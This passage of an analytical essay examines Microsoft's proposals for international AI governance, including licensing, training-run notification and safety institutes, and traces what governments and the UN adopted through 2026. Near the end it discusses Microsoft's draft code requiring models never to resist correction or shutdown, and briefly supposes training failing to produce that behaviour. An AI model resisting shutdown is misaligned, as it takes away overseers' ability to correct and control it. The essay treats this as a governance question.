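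In Microsoft's defense, it would let national authorities decide whether to adopt the standards and invite academics and civil society to help write them. But Skinner argues that national adoption has not made financial standards accountable enough. Trager and colleagues cite a more specific safeguard from the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests and divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. A similar rule would stop AI companies from outvoting everyone else, though it wouldn't remove their advantage in technical knowledge.

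Microsoft also treats the IPCC selectively. It calls the panel "an exemplary model" for building scientific consensus. Microsoft accepts Liverman and Sokona's point that the panel works best when it answers questions from climate negotiators, and suggests that the safety institutes could put questions to AI researchers in the same way. The company leaves out their account of governments weakening the panel's conclusions, and their doubt about whether the most important knowledge of AI is in published research.

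Yet the notification rule partly resolves that doubt. Developers would have to tell their governments about a model's risks before training it, long before any paper about the model could appear. But governments would presumably keep much of this information confidential, so an independent scientific panel could use it only with their permission.

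## How does the volume fit Microsoft's AI policy, and what became of its proposals?

Microsoft had proposed much of this system before it consulted the experts. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), which the company published in May of that year with the subtitle *A Blueprint for the Future*, makes five recommendations:

- build on government safety frameworks, beginning with voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology;
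- require "safety brakes" that let people slow or stop AI systems controlling infrastructure such as power grids;
- give separate legal duties to the companies that make applications, develop models and run data centers;
- publish more about AI systems, and give academics and nonprofits access to computing power;
- set up partnerships between governments and companies to tackle the social problems that new technology brings.

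Under the third recommendation, a new government agency would license the most capable models. Developers would have to notify the agency before a large training run, assess the risks and let outside experts test the model before release. Data centers that trained or ran these models would also need a license, which would depend on their security and possibly on compliance with export controls. Microsoft adapted the banking rule on identifying customers into KY3C, which stands for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. Under KY3C, developers would use only licensed data centers, companies would check who was using sensitive services, and labels would show the public when AI had made a video or recording.

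Microsoft took the plan to Europe a month later. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, which accompanied his speech in Brussels on 29 June, Smith (2023) argued that a system certified as safe in one jurisdiction should qualify as safe in another. He cited ICAO as a precedent, since its common standards mean that an airplane doesn't have to be refitted between Brussels and New York. The Indian edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI* makes the same comparison using a flight from Delhi. Smith also suggested that high-risk systems might need new international regulators modeled on ICAO. He wanted the G7 countries to include licensing in their voluntary code, but the code they agreed on in October does not include it.

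The volume repeated Microsoft's 2023 proposals for notification, customer checks, licensed data centers and mutual recognition. It mainly added a network of safety institutes, information exchange between governments, and the matching of developers' notices with compute providers' reports. It replaced the model license with a "safety approval", which would have a similar effect because a developer without one could not rent the computing power it needed. Microsoft dropped its proposals for a new national agency and new regulators modeled on ICAO, and it mentioned safety brakes only in passing.

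Microsoft had recommended licensing and mutual recognition before the October workshop, so it did not derive either from the case studies. The cases may still have influenced how the company would organize the work across borders. For instance, its retreat from new ICAO-style regulators fits Morse's account of overlapping institutions.

### Microsoft's roles in UN bodies

Natasha Crampton, who signed the volume's foreword with Smith, was also one of the 39 members of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Microsoft discloses in the volume that she served in a personal capacity. This means she did not represent the company, though like any senior employee she still had an interest in its success. James Manyika, a Google executive, was one of the body's two chairs.

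The advisory body's interim report of December 2023, which the volume cites, had already listed seven functions for international AI governance. They include building scientific consensus, harmonizing standards, monitoring risks and widening access to computing power and skills, which correspond closely to Microsoft's four. The two groups had a member in common, so their similar lists, produced within months of each other, are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

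Microsoft also co-chairs UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI with the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica. The council promotes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics to businesses and has compiled an inventory of training resources, which the volume mentions.

The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024 with seven recommendations:

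| UN recommendation | Closest match in Microsoft's proposals |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI | Building scientific consensus, with safety institutes helping to choose the questions |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | Regular meetings of the safety institutes, linked to the AI summits |
| An exchange for AI standards | Common technical standards and guidance |
| A network for developing skills and expertise | AI training and technical assistance |
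| A global fund for AI | Wider access to computing power, mostly through national and corporate spending |
| A global framework for AI data | No direct match |
| A small AI office in the UN Secretariat | No direct match |

The UN report and Microsoft's volume agree most on science, standards and training. They differ on risk, because the UN report recommends neither international notification of training runs nor licenses for compute providers. It considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and concluded that governments might need one later if the risks became more serious. The report also asks for more public money and a larger role for the UN than Microsoft did. Any influence Microsoft had through Crampton's membership was not enough to get the company's most distinctive proposal adopted.

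### Whose interests do the proposals serve?

Licensing was controversial from the start. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that training would become too cheap for licensing to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them. They also expected licensing to concentrate the market, so that the flaws of a few models would spread through many products. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting development would concentrate power in a few companies. He preferred to regulate how people use AI.

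Microsoft had anticipated part of this objection. It wrote that licensed infrastructure need not belong to a large cloud company such as itself, and AI developers or power grid operators could qualify with their own data centers. It expected developers to have several licensed suppliers to choose from. The plan would also burden Microsoft, which would have to secure its facilities, check its customers and report some of them to the government.

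The effect on smaller rivals depends on which activity needs a license. A leading chip of 2024 achieved roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 3,200 such chips for 90 days. A cloud company with a few hundred chips could not host such a run, so a license for training would add nothing to its costs. But Microsoft's proposed license also covers hosting finished models, which takes far less equipment. A small company that wanted to serve a highly capable model to local customers would need the same license as Microsoft, and the fixed cost would burden the small company more. A simpler license for hosting would reduce this problem, although hosts would still have to protect the model from theft.

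Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI raises a different concern. According to Microsoft, it built a supercomputer in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI to develop its models. Under the notification plan, the second report on a training run there would have come from Microsoft, OpenAI's close business partner. Microsoft might well report honestly, especially under threat of losing its license, but it is hardly the independent source required for a check based on matching reports.

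Consistent rules would also save Microsoft money, because it operates in many countries. The public could benefit too, since small exporters can't afford a separate legal team for each market. Microsoft gives the example of BeeOdiversity, a Belgian startup that tests pollen from beehives for pollution and has clients on several continents.

Wider access to AI would enlarge the market for Microsoft's cloud services, but that access can depend on commercial terms, as a project in Kenya shows. In May 2024, the month the volume appeared, Kenya's president, William Ruto, announced a $1 billion data center that Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, would build. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that talks had broken down because the government could not guarantee to pay for as much capacity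 each year as the companies wanted. Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* noted that nobody had formally canceled the project.

Social Cyber Institute's *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* calls the Kenyan project a case of "capacity building as market building". Its case studies were prepared with a generative AI application, and users are told to check them, so the news reports are better evidence. Those reports show that Microsoft wanted guaranteed demand before it would build, which is normal for an expensive investment. They also show why company spending is an unreliable way to provide access in countries that can't offer such guarantees. The global fund that the UN body recommended might have helped,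 though it would not have supplied the missing electricity.

The charge of self-interest is more a reason to change parts of the plan than to reject it. Given Skinner's warning about capture, the obvious change is to have people with no stake in cloud computing set the threshold and the license conditions.

### What became of the proposals?

Governments set up the network of safety institutes but gave it a narrower role than Microsoft had proposed. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have since tested models together and compared methods. It has no power to approve models and does not accredit assessors whose findings other countries must accept.

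The network's politics also changed. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to guard against what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December the network dropped safety from its name in favor of measurement, evaluation and science. Joint work on testing has continued, but given its instructions, the American center is unlikely to sponsor binding international standards.

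President Trump ended the US reporting requirement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when he revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order had required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it.

The European Union, by contrast, kept its threshold of 10²⁵. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. Microsoft had proposed a similar notification rule, but it wanted each developer to answer to its home government, whereas the Act makes an American company that sells a model in Europe report to the Commission. The European rule can work without American cooperation, but it gives the Commission no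 matching report from Washington. Microsoft had cited the difference between the American and European thresholds as a reason for coordination, but the United States now has no federal notification duty equivalent to the European one.

The draft US know-your-customer rule was narrower than Microsoft's version, which would cover domestic customers as well as foreign ones. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. The volume wrongly cites a preliminary notice from September 2021 for this rule, more than two years before the department proposed the reporting of AI training.

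The most ambitious step, licensing compute providers, made even less progress. Biden's order required companies to report large computing clusters, but neither the order nor the European AI Act required a license to operate one. Without licenses, customer checks or safety approval, Microsoft's plan loses the incentives meant to bring developers into the system.

The OECD reporting framework for the G7 code has fared better. The OECD opened it in February 2025, and about twenty organizations, including Microsoft, took part in the first round. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft explains, for example, that staff must notify its Office of Responsible AI about uses that could affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Governments and customers can compare such answers across companies. But participation is voluntary and companies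 describe their own practices, so a published answer doesn't establish that a company follows the procedure it describes. Microsoft had hoped that regulators would build their own requirements on the framework, a much bigger step than publishing the answers.

The UN General Assembly also created the proposed scientific panel and dialogue in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The panel is to summarize research every year without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

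The dialogue gives the AI panel an audience of governments, and Liverman and Sokona credit such an audience for much of the IPCC's influence. But the governments are not negotiating a treaty there and do not have to act on what they hear. The panel covers only nonmilitary AI, which follows Morse's advice to begin where agreement is easiest.

The proposals that survived were for governments to share knowledge or for companies to disclose information about themselves. Proposals to restrict what companies could do mostly failed at the international level, in large part because of the change of government in Washington. Morse had warned that new institutions need the backing of powerful states.

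### Microsoft's positions in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's emphasis shifted in the same period. In *The Golden Opportunity for American AI* (January 2025), Smith urged the United States not to slow its companies with heavy-handed regulation, and focused on investment, training and exports. The essay does not renounce the earlier proposals, and a licensing system for a few very powerful models could be consistent with its advice. But it does not press for licensing or international notification, even though a new administration was about to take office, which suggests that they were no longer priorities for Microsoft.

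Microsoft used the volume's method again. In December 2024 its Office of Responsible AI brought together experts from eight fields to discuss how regulators test risky products. Three of the fields, aviation, nuclear energy and finance, had also appeared in the volume. The other five were cybersecurity, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* presents the experts' case studies and says that the project drew on feedback about the volume. Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* began on 23 June 2025.

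The new cases complicate the licensing plan. Experts on aviation, medicines, medical devices and nuclear energy described strict tests before a product is used. These tests offer strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. With cybersecurity and bank stress tests, regulators may use the results to learn about a risk instead of deciding whether to permit something. The experts on genome editing and nanoscience found it hard to set risk thresholds in the abstract, because the danger depends on the application. If AI resembles those two fields, a government can't learn everything it needs from testing a model before anyone uses it.

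Microsoft concludes that both models and the finished systems that contain them need testing. This is sensible, since a model that helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous in almost any application, while one that screens job applicants needs testing with the employer's data. The emphasis on applications also suits a supplier, because it moves some of the work to customers. Stewart Baker, who wrote the cybersecurity study, observed that early design choices reflect their time, and the experts agreed that such choices are hard to undo. That supports Morse's advice to start with a narrow agreement, because regulators can extend a limited rule more easily than withdraw a broad one.

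Microsoft has also expanded its internal rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires staff to check the company's most advanced models for five dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models, which Microsoft signed in 2025, lists all of these except advanced autonomy. European regulation has thus influenced Microsoft's safety work, although the wider international system the company proposed does not exist.

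Microsoft has kept the promise in its 2023 plan to report on its AI governance every year. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a redesign of the company's internal standard so that the requirements can adapt to new capabilities. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*, the revision reflects Microsoft's different roles as a model developer, platform provider and application seller. The 2023 plan divided legal duties in much the same way.

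On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for public consultation. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. It aims for people to keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, according to the same report. The code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

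Microsoft also made human control a priority in 2023, but with a different safeguard. The safety brakes in its earlier plan included a second way to intervene, in the data center, if the application's controls failed. Under the code, Microsoft instead tries to make the model itself accept being stopped. If training failed to produce that behavior, only an outside control would help. The two safeguards would work best together, but the code covers only Microsoft's own models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. In 2023 the company argued for regulation on the ground that society should not rely on developers' "good judgment and self-restraint alone", but the code is itself a form of self-restraint, since Microsoft writes it and can revise it at will.
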